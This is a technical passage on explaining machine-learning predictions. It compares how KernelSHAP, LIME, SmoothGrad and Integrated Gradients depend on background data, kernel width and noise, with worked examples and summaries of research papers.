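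ShapleyOG had the lowest average error across 14 test functions at every budget from 256 to 8,192 model runs. In the best case, it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many runs. It ranked first in every comparison on the five functions with 64 or more features, but only about third on a function with 13 features, where running the model on every possible mask takes just 8,192 runs.

Choosing the masks takes from under a minute for 1,024 runs to about 15 minutes for 8,192 runs on the larger functions. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when each model run took 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG had the lower error for the same total time when each run took 0.1 seconds or more.

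### Default settings in the shap package

According to its documentation, the SHAP package uses 2d + 2,048 samples for KernelSHAP by default, where d is the number of features. This is enough to cover every mask for up to 11 features, so sampling error matters only with more features than that. With 100 features, the default is 2,248 masks, or about 22 per feature.

The default regularisation can change the attributions much more. Since version 0.47.0, the package has defaulted to `l1_reg="num_features(10)"`, which selects ten features with a Lasso and refits the regression using only those, so every other feature gets an attribution of zero. The earlier default, "auto", selected features only when the sample covered less than 20% of all masks, and used a statistical criterion to choose how many to keep.

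The attributions of the selected features still have to add up to the full difference in output, so they include whatever the dropped features contributed. In a linear model with 20 features that each contribute 1 to the output, every Shapley value is 1, but the default setting gives ten features an average attribution of 2 and the other ten 0. Features with identical effects then have different attributions, which violates symmetry, and drawing more masks doesn't correct this.

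Selecting features makes sense when only a few matter. In Lundberg and Lee's 2016 experiments, one decision tree used only 3 of 100 features, and a Lasso-based regression estimated its Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over random orders did. But users rarely know beforehand how many features a model relies on. For a table with 30 columns, passing `l1_reg="num_features(30)"` keeps all of them in the regression, so any zero in the result comes from the model's behaviour on the sampled masks rather than from a limit on how many features the explanation can include.

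## Filling in removed features: how background data set SHAP's neighbourhood

The Shapley kernel determines how many of the original values each copy of the input keeps. SHAP replaces the rest with values from background data, so the choice of that data determines which region of inputs the model runs on.

### Three sources of replacement values

There are three common ways to define v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present.

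- Baseline: every removed feature takes its value from one fixed row, and v(S) is the output on that single copy.
- Marginal: the removed values come from a row of background data, and v(S) is the average output over many rows. KernelSHAP normally works this way.
- Conditional: the removed values come from the distribution they have among cases that share the kept values, and v(S) is again an average.

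*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines all three and shows that they can give very different attributions for the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem can't be used to choose between them, because it applies only once v is fixed.

Marginal attributions are the baseline attributions averaged over the background rows. They add up to f(x) minus the model's average output on those rows, so they explain how the model's output for this case differs from its average for that group.

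Averaging the model's output over the background rows can give different SHAP values from using the average row as the background. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the output is 1. With two background rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to explain, and each feature gets 0.25. The average row is (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to explain, and each feature gets 0.375.

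### How the background can reverse a sign

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, returning feature i changes the average output by the same amount whichever other features are present. Its marginal attribution is therefore

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − background mean of feature i).

Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every thousand euros of income, and an applicant earns €40,000. If the background data set contains all applicants, whose mean income is €50,000, SHAP assigns income −20 points. If it contains only refused applicants, whose mean income is €30,000, SHAP assigns income +20 points. Both values are correct, because the applicant earns less than the average applicant but more than the average refused applicant.

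At (1, 2, 3), the running example, f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₁x₂x₃, has attributions of (2.97, 2, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and (4.97, −2, 4) with a baseline of (0, 4, 0). The output is 0 at both baselines, so both sets of attributions add up to 6.974, but the attribution for x₂ changes sign because restoring x₂ to its original value now lowers it from 4 to 2.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat this dependence as useful. For someone refused a loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get an attribution of zero, so the explanation covers only features the applicant can change. Where no single baseline is an obvious choice, they suggest averaging over random rows.

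### Marginal or conditional replacement

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement, then reduce it to marginal replacement by assuming that the features are independent. The two methods give different results when features are correlated, and researchers disagree about whether marginal replacement is a crude approximation or the right definition.

Suppose a model uses only income, f(x) = x₁, but the data also contain years of education, x₂. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8, so someone with x₂ = 2 has an expected income of 1.6. When only education is present, conditional replacement therefore sets v to 1.6, while marginal replacement sets it to 0.

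| Input (x₁, x₂) | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 0 | −0.8, 0.8 |

Conditional replacement gives education an attribution of 0.8 in both rows, although the model never reads that column. Marginal replacement avoids this but creates implausible people. When a copy keeps x₁ = 2 and draws x₂ from the whole table, education is below average half the time, compared with about 0.4% of the time among real people with x₁ = 2.

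*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal replacement on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, so a feature's effect is what happens when someone sets that input and lets the others vary as usual. Observing a value is different because it also gives information about the other features, as when a high level of education is evidence of a high income. On this view, the marginal replacement that Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation is the correct quantity, and better estimates of the conditional version make SHAP worse.

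Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers fed into the model. This distinction also suggests a reply to the complaint about implausible people, since a model returns an output for any numbers, whether or not they describe anyone. The reply is sound as a defence of the definition, but it gives no reason to care about outputs where the model had no training data. Models can behave differently on unrealistic copies than on real inputs, so explanations based on those copies are unreliable evidence.

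Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditional replacement on practical grounds. In a linear model they trained on a diabetes dataset, seven of the ten features had a weight of zero, yet all seven received non-zero conditional attributions. An auditor checking that a model ignores a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

A conditional attribution can also fall when the feature's value and the output both rise. In one of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data consist of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal shares. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 raises the output by 1, but the attribution of y drops from 16.1 to −7.9. In these data, y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so y = 0 is evidence of a high output.

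Conditional distributions are also hard to estimate. If each value in the input is unique in the data, keeping any one feature leaves the input itself as the only matching row. The first feature added back therefore accounts for the whole change in the prediction, and because SHAP averages over every order of adding features, they all get the same attribution. Matching on similar rather than identical values avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

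Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional replacement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want v(S) to be the best guess at the model's prediction given only the features in S, and the conditional average is the guess that minimises expected squared error. By this definition, the credit to education is legitimate, because learning that a person is highly educated changes what one expects the model to predict.

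One way to estimate the conditional distribution is to weight the training rows by how close they are to the input on the kept features. Another is to assume that the data follow a Gaussian distribution. A combined method uses the weighted rows when a copy keeps up to three features and the Gaussian assumption when it keeps more. In a simulation with ten skewed features, its average error was 0.20, compared with 1.18 for ordinary KernelSHAP. In a model of mortgage default with 28 features, the group of related features that lowered one customer's predicted risk most according to KernelSHAP raised it most according to the combined method.

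Both sides also report experiments in which their own version is more accurate, but these can't settle the dispute because each experiment assumes the definition it is meant to support. Aas and colleagues measure error against exact conditional Shapley values, while Janzing and colleagues use wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean), which is the marginal attribution.

Marginal replacement suits a user who wants to know which features the model uses, while conditional replacement suits one who wants to know what can be inferred about the prediction from a feature's value. Neither is enough for every audit. If a model doesn't use ethnicity directly but uses postcode as a stand-in for it, marginal replacement gives ethnicity an attribution of zero, and only conditional replacement shows the connection.

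*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another method, for users who know how the features affect one another. The method credits a feature with its total effect on the prediction, including effects through other features, and can separate direct from indirect effects. In the example, education would get credit only to the extent that it raises income.

### Why a global background makes SHAP less local

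*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that SHAP can credit a feature that has no effect near the input, even when all features are independent and the computation is exact. In the paper's example, the model is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is negative and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an input with a negative x₆, x₃ and x₄ have no effect unless x₆ changes sign.

SHAP still credits them, because some copies replace x₆ with a positive value. In half of all orders x₃ returns before x₆, and if half the background rows have a positive x₆, the attribution of x₃ is

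¼ × a₃ × (x₃ − mean of x₃).

That is a quarter of what x₃ would get if the model always used it. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the inputs into regions where the same features matter and reporting each feature's importance within each region. This loses some detail about individual inputs but excludes the other regions.

### Neighbourhood SHAP

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the background. Its method, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives each background row the weight exp(−D²/ν²), where D is the distance between the row and the input on the removed features. v(S) then becomes a weighted average over the rows instead of a plain one. This gives SHAP a kernel width ν, as in LIME, but the distance depends on the feature values, not the number of removed features.

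Their example is a model with a jump:

f(x) = 2x₂² if x₁ is positive, and −x₂² otherwise.

The input is (x₁, 2), and the background columns are independent and standard normal. For any positive x₁, the average output is 0.5 with both features removed, 2 with only one kept and 8 with both kept. The SHAP value of x₁ is therefore ½[(2 − 0.5) + (8 − 2)] = 3.75, however far the input is from the jump. For any negative x₁, it is −3.75.

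The table compares these values with exact results for Neighbourhood SHAP and for a linear model fitted to x₁ and x₂ with the same weights, both at ν = 1. Each cell gives the result for x₁, then x₂. The linear model's results are slopes, so only their signs and trends can be compared with the other values.

| x₁ | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Local linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.75, −0.75 | −1.14, −1.54 | 2.25, −1.67 |
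| −0.1 | −3.75, −0.75 | −4.16, −0.60 | 4.35, 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 3.75, 3.75 | 4.16, 2.49 | 4.35, 1.70 |
| 1 | 3.75, 3.75 | 1.14, 3.43 | 2.25, 4.34 |

Neighbourhood SHAP gives x₁ a large attribution near the jump and a small one away from it, where few nearby rows lie on the other side. At x₁ = −0.1, the linear fit gives x₂ a positive slope, although raising x₂ there lowers the output. The fit uses one slope for both sides of the jump, and the positive side is steeper. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found in their simulation that x₂'s slope had the wrong sign when x₁ was between about −0.4 and 0. The exact calculation gives a range of −0.37 to 0.

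They take this as an argument against local linear models, but the width is also a cause. At ν = 0.5, the stretch with the wrong sign shrinks to the interval from −0.16 to 0. The linear fit still poorly describes any neighbourhood that contains the jump, whatever the width.

### What happens as the width shrinks

A very wide kernel gives ordinary SHAP. As the kernel width ν shrinks, the attributions go to zero wherever the model is continuous, because they add up to f(x) minus the average output nearby, and that difference shrinks to zero. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore rescale the attributions before comparing widths, for example by dividing each by the sum of their absolute values.

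For a linear model with independent standard normal columns, every attribution is multiplied by ν²/(ν² + 2), so the ranking stays the same. For other models the ranking can change. The results below are for the running example with the same kind of background.

| ν | Attributions of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|
| very large | 2.97, 2, 2 |
| 1 | 1.71, 1.41, 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.008, 0.030, 0.030 |

At ν = 0.1, x₁ drops from first place to last. The ripple lowers the model's output at this input by 0.026, which is very small compared with 2.97 but large once the other contributions have shrunk almost to zero. Rescaling restores the size of the contributions but doesn't remove the ripple's influence.

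As in LIME, a narrow kernel makes the estimates noisy, especially for unusual inputs. In experiments on bicycle rentals by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, the standard error of the attribution for the hour of day was about 582 with a narrow kernel and 128 with ordinary SHAP. They suggest choosing a width that gives the closest quarter of the rows no more than three quarters of the total weight. They also recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths. With a fixed set of rows, this requires no extra model runs because only the weights change.

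Such plots can show an attribution changing sign. For one hot day in the bicycle data, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, and Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow kernel gave it a negative one. The correlation between temperature and rentals is 0.47 over the whole dataset but −0.08 among days of similar temperature. For one home in a Boston housing dataset, the share of lower-status residents went from a negative attribution to a positive one. Its correlation with price is −0.76 overall and 0.15 among similar neighbourhoods.

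These correlations make the reversals plausible, but they describe the data, not the model, and −0.08 is close to zero. A more direct test used the attributions to predict the model's output on altered inputs. Attributions computed with narrow kernels predicted outputs near the original input better than those computed with wide kernels. The advantage was smaller for datasets with more features, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of measuring meaningful distances in many dimensions.

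Weighting also makes the copies more realistic. When the data lie on a ring, ordinary SHAP mixes coordinates from different points and creates many copies off the ring. With ν = 0.1, the rows with substantial weight are close to the input, so the mixtures stay close to the ring too. This reduces the main drawback of marginal replacement without crediting features the model doesn't use, if there are enough real rows near the input.

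### How many background rows are enough

With 100 features, 100 background rows and the default number of masks, KernelSHAP runs the model 224,800 times for one explanation, so users have a strong reason to keep the background small.

For a linear model and K random background rows, the standard error of an attribution is the feature's weight times its standard deviation, divided by √K. At K = 100, this is a tenth of the attribution of a value one standard deviation from the mean. An error of this size barely changes the overall pattern of attributions, but it can reverse the order of two features with similar attributions.

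Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens. They explained the same predictions five times, each time with a different random set of 100 background rows, which they say is a common number in the SHAP package's tutorials and documentation. For a transformer model trained on a large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The dataset has ten features, and the budget of 1,024 masks covers every possible mask, so the change in background rows probably caused the disagreement.

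On two smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs. This may be partly because 100 rows are a much larger share of a small dataset, so two random samples overlap more. The numerical differences between runs were small throughout, so a user who checked only their size would have missed the reordering. Confident predictions weren't reliably more stable than uncertain ones.

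Replacing the random rows with the centres of k-means clusters makes repeated runs agree much better. However, Hwang and colleagues found that on the large credit dataset, the resulting attributions were about three to eight times as far from those computed with the full training data. Weighted cluster centres have the same mean as the data, so they give the correct attributions for a linear model. For other models, they change what the attributions measure, because each centre is an average that may not resemble any real row. A method that selects real rows to match the data's distribution reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

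Feature importances averaged over many predictions stabilise with fewer background rows than individual explanations do. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement alternative, compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows. The average importance of each feature over the test set was similar for all four, and the difference between 150 and 200 rows was negligible. This supports using 200 rows to summarise this model, but gives little assurance that the explanation of any single prediction is stable. For individual explanations, Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stability kept improving from 100 to 1,000 rows.

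More rows reduce the sampling error, but they don't fix an unsuitable comparison group. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selected background rows that resembled the anomaly being explained. For a medical clinic, this reduced the variability of KernelSHAP's attributions across anomalies by 35.7% compared with random rows. For a retail store, only one of the SHAP variants showed a statistically significant reduction. Lower variability is also weak evidence of a better explanation here, because a background closer to the input tends to shrink the attributions, as in Neighbourhood SHAP.

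A user should therefore choose the comparison group before looking at any attributions, and report it with them. If the model is fast enough, using every row of that group as background data removes the background sampling error. Otherwise, repeating the explanation with several random sets of rows shows which parts of the feature ranking are stable. Using one fixed set for all explanations makes them comparable but hides the sampling error, because they all depend on the same randomly chosen rows.

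## How the three methods relate to each other and to the gradient

The noise level, the kernel width and the background data affect where a method runs the model. When these settings match, some of the methods compute the same numbers. With enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the same explanation as C-LIME, and a SHAP value is a LIME coefficient averaged over every inclusion probability. Someone who knows these links can often trace a disagreement between two explanations to a single setting.

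### Averaging slopes and fitting a line

C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear function w·a + c to the outputs by ordinary least squares. All copies count equally, and the method never computes a gradient. SmoothGrad uses the same kind of copies but averages their gradients. Theorem 1 in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* states that both methods approach the same limit as the number of copies grows:

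Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

Here a is a noisy copy of the input, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) is a vector whose entry i is the covariance between feature i of the copy and the model's output. For independent noise with standard deviation σ, the limit for feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ².

For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for a regression slope. The mean of the copies is x, so the best intercept is c = E[f(a)] − w·x. Substituting this and setting the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to w to zero gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)). With one feature, w is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a.

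For SmoothGrad, the limit follows from Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts applied to the Gaussian density. With one feature, the density p of the copies satisfies

p′(a) = −(a − x) p(a)/σ².

Integrating by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = (1/σ²) ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da.

The last integral is cov(a, f(a)). The boundary term vanishes if f grows more slowly than the Gaussian tails shrink. With several features and independent noise, the same step works for each feature.

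The integration by parts requires f to be continuous, although the paper states the theorem for any function. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold one unit below the input, and σ = 1. SmoothGrad returns 0, as it does for a decision tree, while C-LIME's slope tends to 0.24. C-LIME can therefore explain trees and forests.

The noise also has to be Gaussian for the average slope to equal the slope of a least-squares line through the outputs. In the running example, f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3), uniform noise between −0.09 and 0.09 gives an average slope of 5.95 for x₁, because the ripple's slope is positive at the input but negative on average over the noisy copies. A least-squares line through the outputs on the same copies has a slope of 7.00. With Gaussian noise, the two slopes would be equal at every σ.

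As σ goes to 0, the copies move closer to x and the average gradient approaches the gradient at x, provided that f is smooth near x. In the running example, the first entry of the average gradient is 11.68 at σ = 0.005 and 11.82 in the limit. At a kink, the limit is the average of the slopes on the two sides, which is ½ for ReLU at 0.

Tan and colleagues derive the same limit with a surrogate that has no intercept. They fit it to the noise vector, a − x, which has a mean of zero, so the intercept makes no difference with unlimited copies. With a finite number, omitting it makes the slopes much less precise, because the model's average output then acts as noise in the regression. In the running example at σ = 0.1, the first slope fitted to 50 copies has a standard error of about 10 without an intercept and 0.13 with one.

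A ridge penalty also changes the limit. An appendix to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* shows that, for independent noise, a penalty of λ on the average squared error multiplies every slope by σ²/(σ² + λ). The LIME package instead adds a penalty of 1 to the summed error, which is equivalent to λ = 1/n for n copies. With 5,000 copies, the slopes are 0.98 times their unpenalised size at σ = 0.1 but only 0.33 times at σ = 0.01. The ranking of the features doesn't change.

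### Why a small noise level makes explanations less stable

Theorem 2 in the same paper concerns two nearby inputs. If the gradient is never longer than G, moving the input by a distance r changes the expected SmoothGrad or C-LIME explanation by at most

Gr/(2σ).

The constant in the theorem's bound is too small. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1 and the expected explanation changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0, but the theorem allows at most 0.5/σ. The proof omits a factor of two when it compares the two Gaussian clouds, and restoring it gives a bound of Gr/σ. Halving the noise level σ still doubles the bound.

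Two average gradients can never differ by more than 2G, so the corrected bound adds information only for inputs less than 2σ apart. When σ is very small, such inputs are almost identical. The bound can't do better because averaging with a small σ can leave large differences between the gradients at nearby inputs. For example, the slopes of x + 0.1 sin(50x) at two inputs 0.063 apart can differ by 10. SmoothGrad reduces this difference to 0.00004 at σ = 0.1, but only to 6.1 at σ = 0.02.

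Stability alone is weak evidence of a good explanation. A very large σ makes the explanations of all inputs alike, because each averages over nearly the same region. The theorem describes expected explanations, so sampling error can still make two explanations of the same input differ.

### The cost of each method in copies

SmoothGrad needs access to the model's gradients but can produce an estimate from a single perturbed copy of the input. C-LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it also works when gradients are unavailable. However, determining its intercept and the slopes for all d input features takes at least d + 1 copies, or 150,529 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

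*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* found that the two explanations agree closely at about 100 copies on three datasets: 1,000 simulated points in two dimensions, 10,503 Polish companies labelled by whether they went bankrupt, and 12,330 online shopping sessions labelled by whether they ended in a purchase. The researchers measured the distance between the two explanations for each test row at σ = 1. They had standardised the columns of the two real datasets, so σ = 1 is one standard deviation of each column. With 15 columns, a typical copy lies nearly four standard deviations from the input, so the test compares explanations over a wide region.

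The stability test measured the largest change in the explanation across ten neighbours of each row, generated with noise of 0.1. For SmoothGrad, this change levelled off at about 200 noisy copies of the input, and at a lower value than for C-LIME. Both methods converge to the same explanation as the number of copies grows, so C-LIME's larger change must come from sampling error.

On the bankruptcy data, the explanations also converged more slowly for a network with 86% accuracy than for the same network after further training raised its accuracy to 96%. The paper doesn't explain this result, and one pair of networks isn't enough to establish a pattern.

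SmoothGrad converged faster in these tests, but which method converges faster depends on the model. For a smooth function of one feature and a small σ, C-LIME needs about 2.5 times as many copies as SmoothGrad for the same accuracy. A fast ripple in the function can reverse this, because it makes the gradient vary widely while the output barely changes. In the running example with 50 copies, the standard errors of the first entry are as follows.

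| σ | SmoothGrad | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Theorem 3 gives a number of copies that is sufficient for C-LIME to come within a distance t of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ. For outputs between −1 and 1, it is a constant times

d ln(d/δ) / min(tσ², tσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. For small σ the second term in the minimum is the smallest, so the bound grows as 1/σ⁶, and halving the noise level multiplies it by 64. On the bankruptcy data, however, both methods converged faster as σ² fell from 1 to 0.1 and 0.01.

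The researchers suspect that their worst-case treatment of the sampled covariance matrix causes this mismatch. The theorem's weak assumption about the model also contributes. It requires only that the output stay between −1 and 1, so the output could swing across that whole range within a distance of σ, however small σ is. C-LIME estimates slopes by dividing changes in output by distances of about σ, so a small σ magnifies any such swings. But a trained network with smooth activations is almost linear on a small enough scale, and least squares recovers a linear function exactly from d + 1 copies.

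The pessimism is justified, for example, when outputs are rounded. If an interface reports probabilities to two decimals, it often returns identical outputs for copies of the input perturbed at σ = 0.001, and the fitted slopes are mostly rounding error.

The proof of Theorem 3 also leaves out the intercept, although the paper's definition of C-LIME includes one. The bound contains ‖x‖ because of this omission. If the surrogate has an intercept, shifting the input and the model by the same amount changes ‖x‖ but doesn't make the slopes harder to estimate.

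### Averaging LIME over the inclusion probability

The two mask methods, LIME and SHAP, are also related to each other. If LIME uses Euclidean distance and unlimited copies, and fits its linear model with an intercept and no penalty, its coefficient for feature i is the average effect of adding that feature when each of the other features is present with probability q. This coefficient is written wᵢ(q) below. Marichal and Mathonet proved this property of weighted linear fits in game-theoretic terms six years before LIME appeared, in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010).

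The Shapley value is the average of this coefficient over all inclusion probabilities from 0 to 1:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ wᵢ(q) dq.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced the result. To see why it holds, suppose each feature returns at a random time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the others. Every order of return is then equally likely, so the expected credit of feature i is its Shapley value. If feature i returns at time q, each of the others has already returned with probability q, so the expected credit is wᵢ(q). Averaging wᵢ(q) over q gives the integral.

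This follows from the weights. If each of the other d − 1 features is included independently with probability q, the probability that exactly the set S is present is q^|S| (1 − q)^(d−1−|S|). Integrating over q from 0 to 1 gives |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!, which is the weight of S in the Shapley formula.

In the running example with a baseline of 0, the coefficients are 0.974 + 6q² for x₁ and 6q² for x₂ and x₃. The average of 6q² over q from 0 to 1 is 2, so the averaged coefficients are the SHAP values, (2.97, 2, 2).

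| Inclusion probability | Coefficients of x₁, x₂, x₃ | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97, 0, 0 | Effect of adding each feature to the baseline |
| 0.5 | 2.47, 1.5, 1.5 | Banzhaf value (LIME with a very wide kernel) |
| 1 | 6.97, 6, 6 | Leave-one-out effect (LIME with a very narrow kernel) |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 2.97, 2, 2 | Shapley value |

The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, averages a feature's effect over all sets of other features with equal weight. These values don't have to add up to the difference in output. In the running example, the three values sum to 5.47 instead of 6.974, and the shortfall can be much larger. When the only term is a product of ten features, their Banzhaf values add up to about 2% of it.

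Marichal and Mathonet also show that the Banzhaf and Shapley values differ in how the probability of including each feature is drawn. The average effect is the Banzhaf value if each feature has its own probability, drawn separately and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the Shapley value if all the features share one randomly drawn probability. Sharing the probability makes nearly empty and nearly full copies much more common, which matches the heavy weight that the Shapley kernel gives both.

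Varying LIME's kernel width can't reproduce SHAP's average over the full range of q, because this kernel never gives a q below 0.5. Averaging 6q² over only the upper half of the range gives 3.5 instead of 2. A single width can happen to match SHAP. At ν = 1.79, q is 0.577 and LIME returns exactly (2.97, 2, 2). This match is possible because the example has only one interaction, which involves three features. Matching SHAP would require q = 0.5 for an interaction between two features and q = 0.77 for one among ten, so no single width works for a model that contains all three interactions.

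*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) estimates the integral by sampling masks. The method steps through equally spaced values of q, draws two masks at each, measures every feature's effect under each mask and averages the results. For neural networks trained on two datasets, these estimates varied less than averages over random orders. A second version reduces the variance further by using only values of q up to 0.5 and pairing each mask with its complement, which serves as a mask drawn with probability 1 − q.

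Using evenly spaced values of q adds an error that more masks don't remove. For example, the average of 6q² over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 is 2.25, while the exact average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 2. Drawing q at random for each mask would avoid this error.

### LIME and SHAP as gradients

Owen's integral also connects the mask methods to gradients. Let V(q₁, …, q_d) be the model's average output when the copies keep each feature i independently with probability qᵢ. This function is the multilinear extension. For the running example,

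V = 0.974q₁ + 6q₁q₂q₃.

The partial derivative of V with respect to qᵢ is the average effect of adding feature i. Under the conditions above, LIME's coefficients are therefore the gradient of V at (q, …, q). The SHAP values are the average of the gradient of V along the diagonal from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this form to compute exact Shapley values as a reference for its experiments.

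Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, which is the same calculation with f in place of V. SHAP is thus Integrated Gradients applied to V, a smoothed version of the model. SmoothGrad also takes the gradient of a smoothed model, but it smooths with Gaussian noise. It measures how the average output changes with a feature's value, whereas LIME measures how the average output changes with the probability of keeping the feature.

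Smoothing does not change the slopes of a linear model. The noise methods return the weight wᵢ, while LIME at any width, SHAP and the leave-one-out effect all return wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Multiplying a noise method's result by xᵢ − bᵢ therefore gives exactly the value the others return.

For other models, the converted results are still in the same units but can differ. The table compares them for the running example, where the model's output is 6.974 and its output at the baseline is 0.

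| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient × input | 11.82 | 6 | 6 | 23.82 |
| SmoothGrad × input, σ = 0.1 | 7.00 | 6 | 6 | 19.00 |
| LIME, ν = 0.25 | 6.97 | 6 | 6 | 18.97 |
| SHAP | 2.97 | 2 | 2 | 6.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.97 | 2 | 2 | 6.97 |

The local gradient exceeds SmoothGrad by the ripple's slope of 4.82. SmoothGrad exceeds narrow LIME by only 0.026, which is how much the ripple lowers the output at x₁ = 1. LIME includes this drop because it compares the outputs at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0.

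SmoothGrad and narrow LIME match on x₂ and x₃ because this model is linear along each of those features, so the slope times the distance to the baseline equals the drop in output when the feature is removed. For other functions, the two quantities can differ. For x² at x = 3, the slope times the input is 18, but removing the feature lowers the output by 9. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, SmoothGrad times input is almost 0 at σ = 0.1, while LIME and SHAP both return 1.

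The results of 6 and 2 differ because the copies are centred in different places. Adding noise keeps the average copy at x, while masking with a baseline of 0 and inclusion probability q moves it to qx, part of the way to the baseline. At q = 0.5 that point is (0.5, 1, 1.5), where the product's slope in x₂ is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Multiplying by x₂ = 2 gives 1.5, LIME's coefficient for a very wide kernel. SHAP averages over all such points between the baseline and x. Increasing SmoothGrad's σ doesn't close the gap, because the average of x₁x₃ over independent noise around x stays at 3.

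SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree here because the only interaction is a plain product. They differ for x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0. SHAP gives each feature ½, since removing either one reduces the output to 0. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ ⅔ and x₂ ⅓, because the output is more sensitive to x₁ along the line from the baseline to the input.

### Default settings that break the links

For tabular data, LIME's link to SmoothGrad holds only when the LIME package's binning is off and `sample_around_instance=True`. The weighted copies then follow a Gaussian centred on the input. LIME's coefficients approach SmoothGrad's result with a noise level of ν/√(1 + ν²) standard deviations per column, apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty and provided SmoothGrad keeps the signs of the gradients.

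For images and text, the link to SHAP does not hold under LIME's default cosine distance, because no single q describes the weights it produces. A user can restore the link by drawing masks at a chosen q, weighting them equally and fitting a surrogate with an intercept and no penalty. The intercept is necessary even with unlimited copies.

Limiting the number of features distorts the remaining coefficients less in LIME than in KernelSHAP. When masks keep features independently, the features are uncorrelated, so the effect of dropping one from the regression on the other coefficients approaches zero as the number of samples grows. In KernelSHAP, the regression shifts the dropped feature's contribution to the remaining features.

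To give the same result, LIME and SHAP must also replace removed features with the same values. For images, a SHAP user might choose black instead of LIME's default mean colour. For tables, SHAP compares the input's exact value with the background rows, while LIME compares bins by default. If a model has slope 1 on a standard normal column, an input of 0.1 gets an attribution of about 0.43 from default LIME and 0.1 from SHAP.

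### One framework for eight methods

Han and colleagues describe SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP as ways of fitting a linear model to the black-box model near the input, which they call local function approximation. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in the loss, the measure of error that the fit minimises. Squared error compares the two models' outputs, while gradient matching compares their gradients at each perturbed copy of the input. The linear model has a constant gradient w, and the average squared difference is smallest when w is the mean of the black-box model's gradients. Gradient matching therefore reproduces SmoothGrad exactly on any given set of copies, whereas the squared-error fit agrees with SmoothGrad only in the limit of many copies.

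| Method | Copies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Local gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, σ close to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x times one random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | x times one random number close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x times a mask, weighted by the proximity kernel | Squared error |
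| KernelSHAP | x times a mask, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Leave-one-out | x with one feature removed | Squared error on the drop in output |

In this framework, the LIME and KernelSHAP surrogates have no intercept, so its version of LIME doesn't give the average effects that Owen's integral requires.

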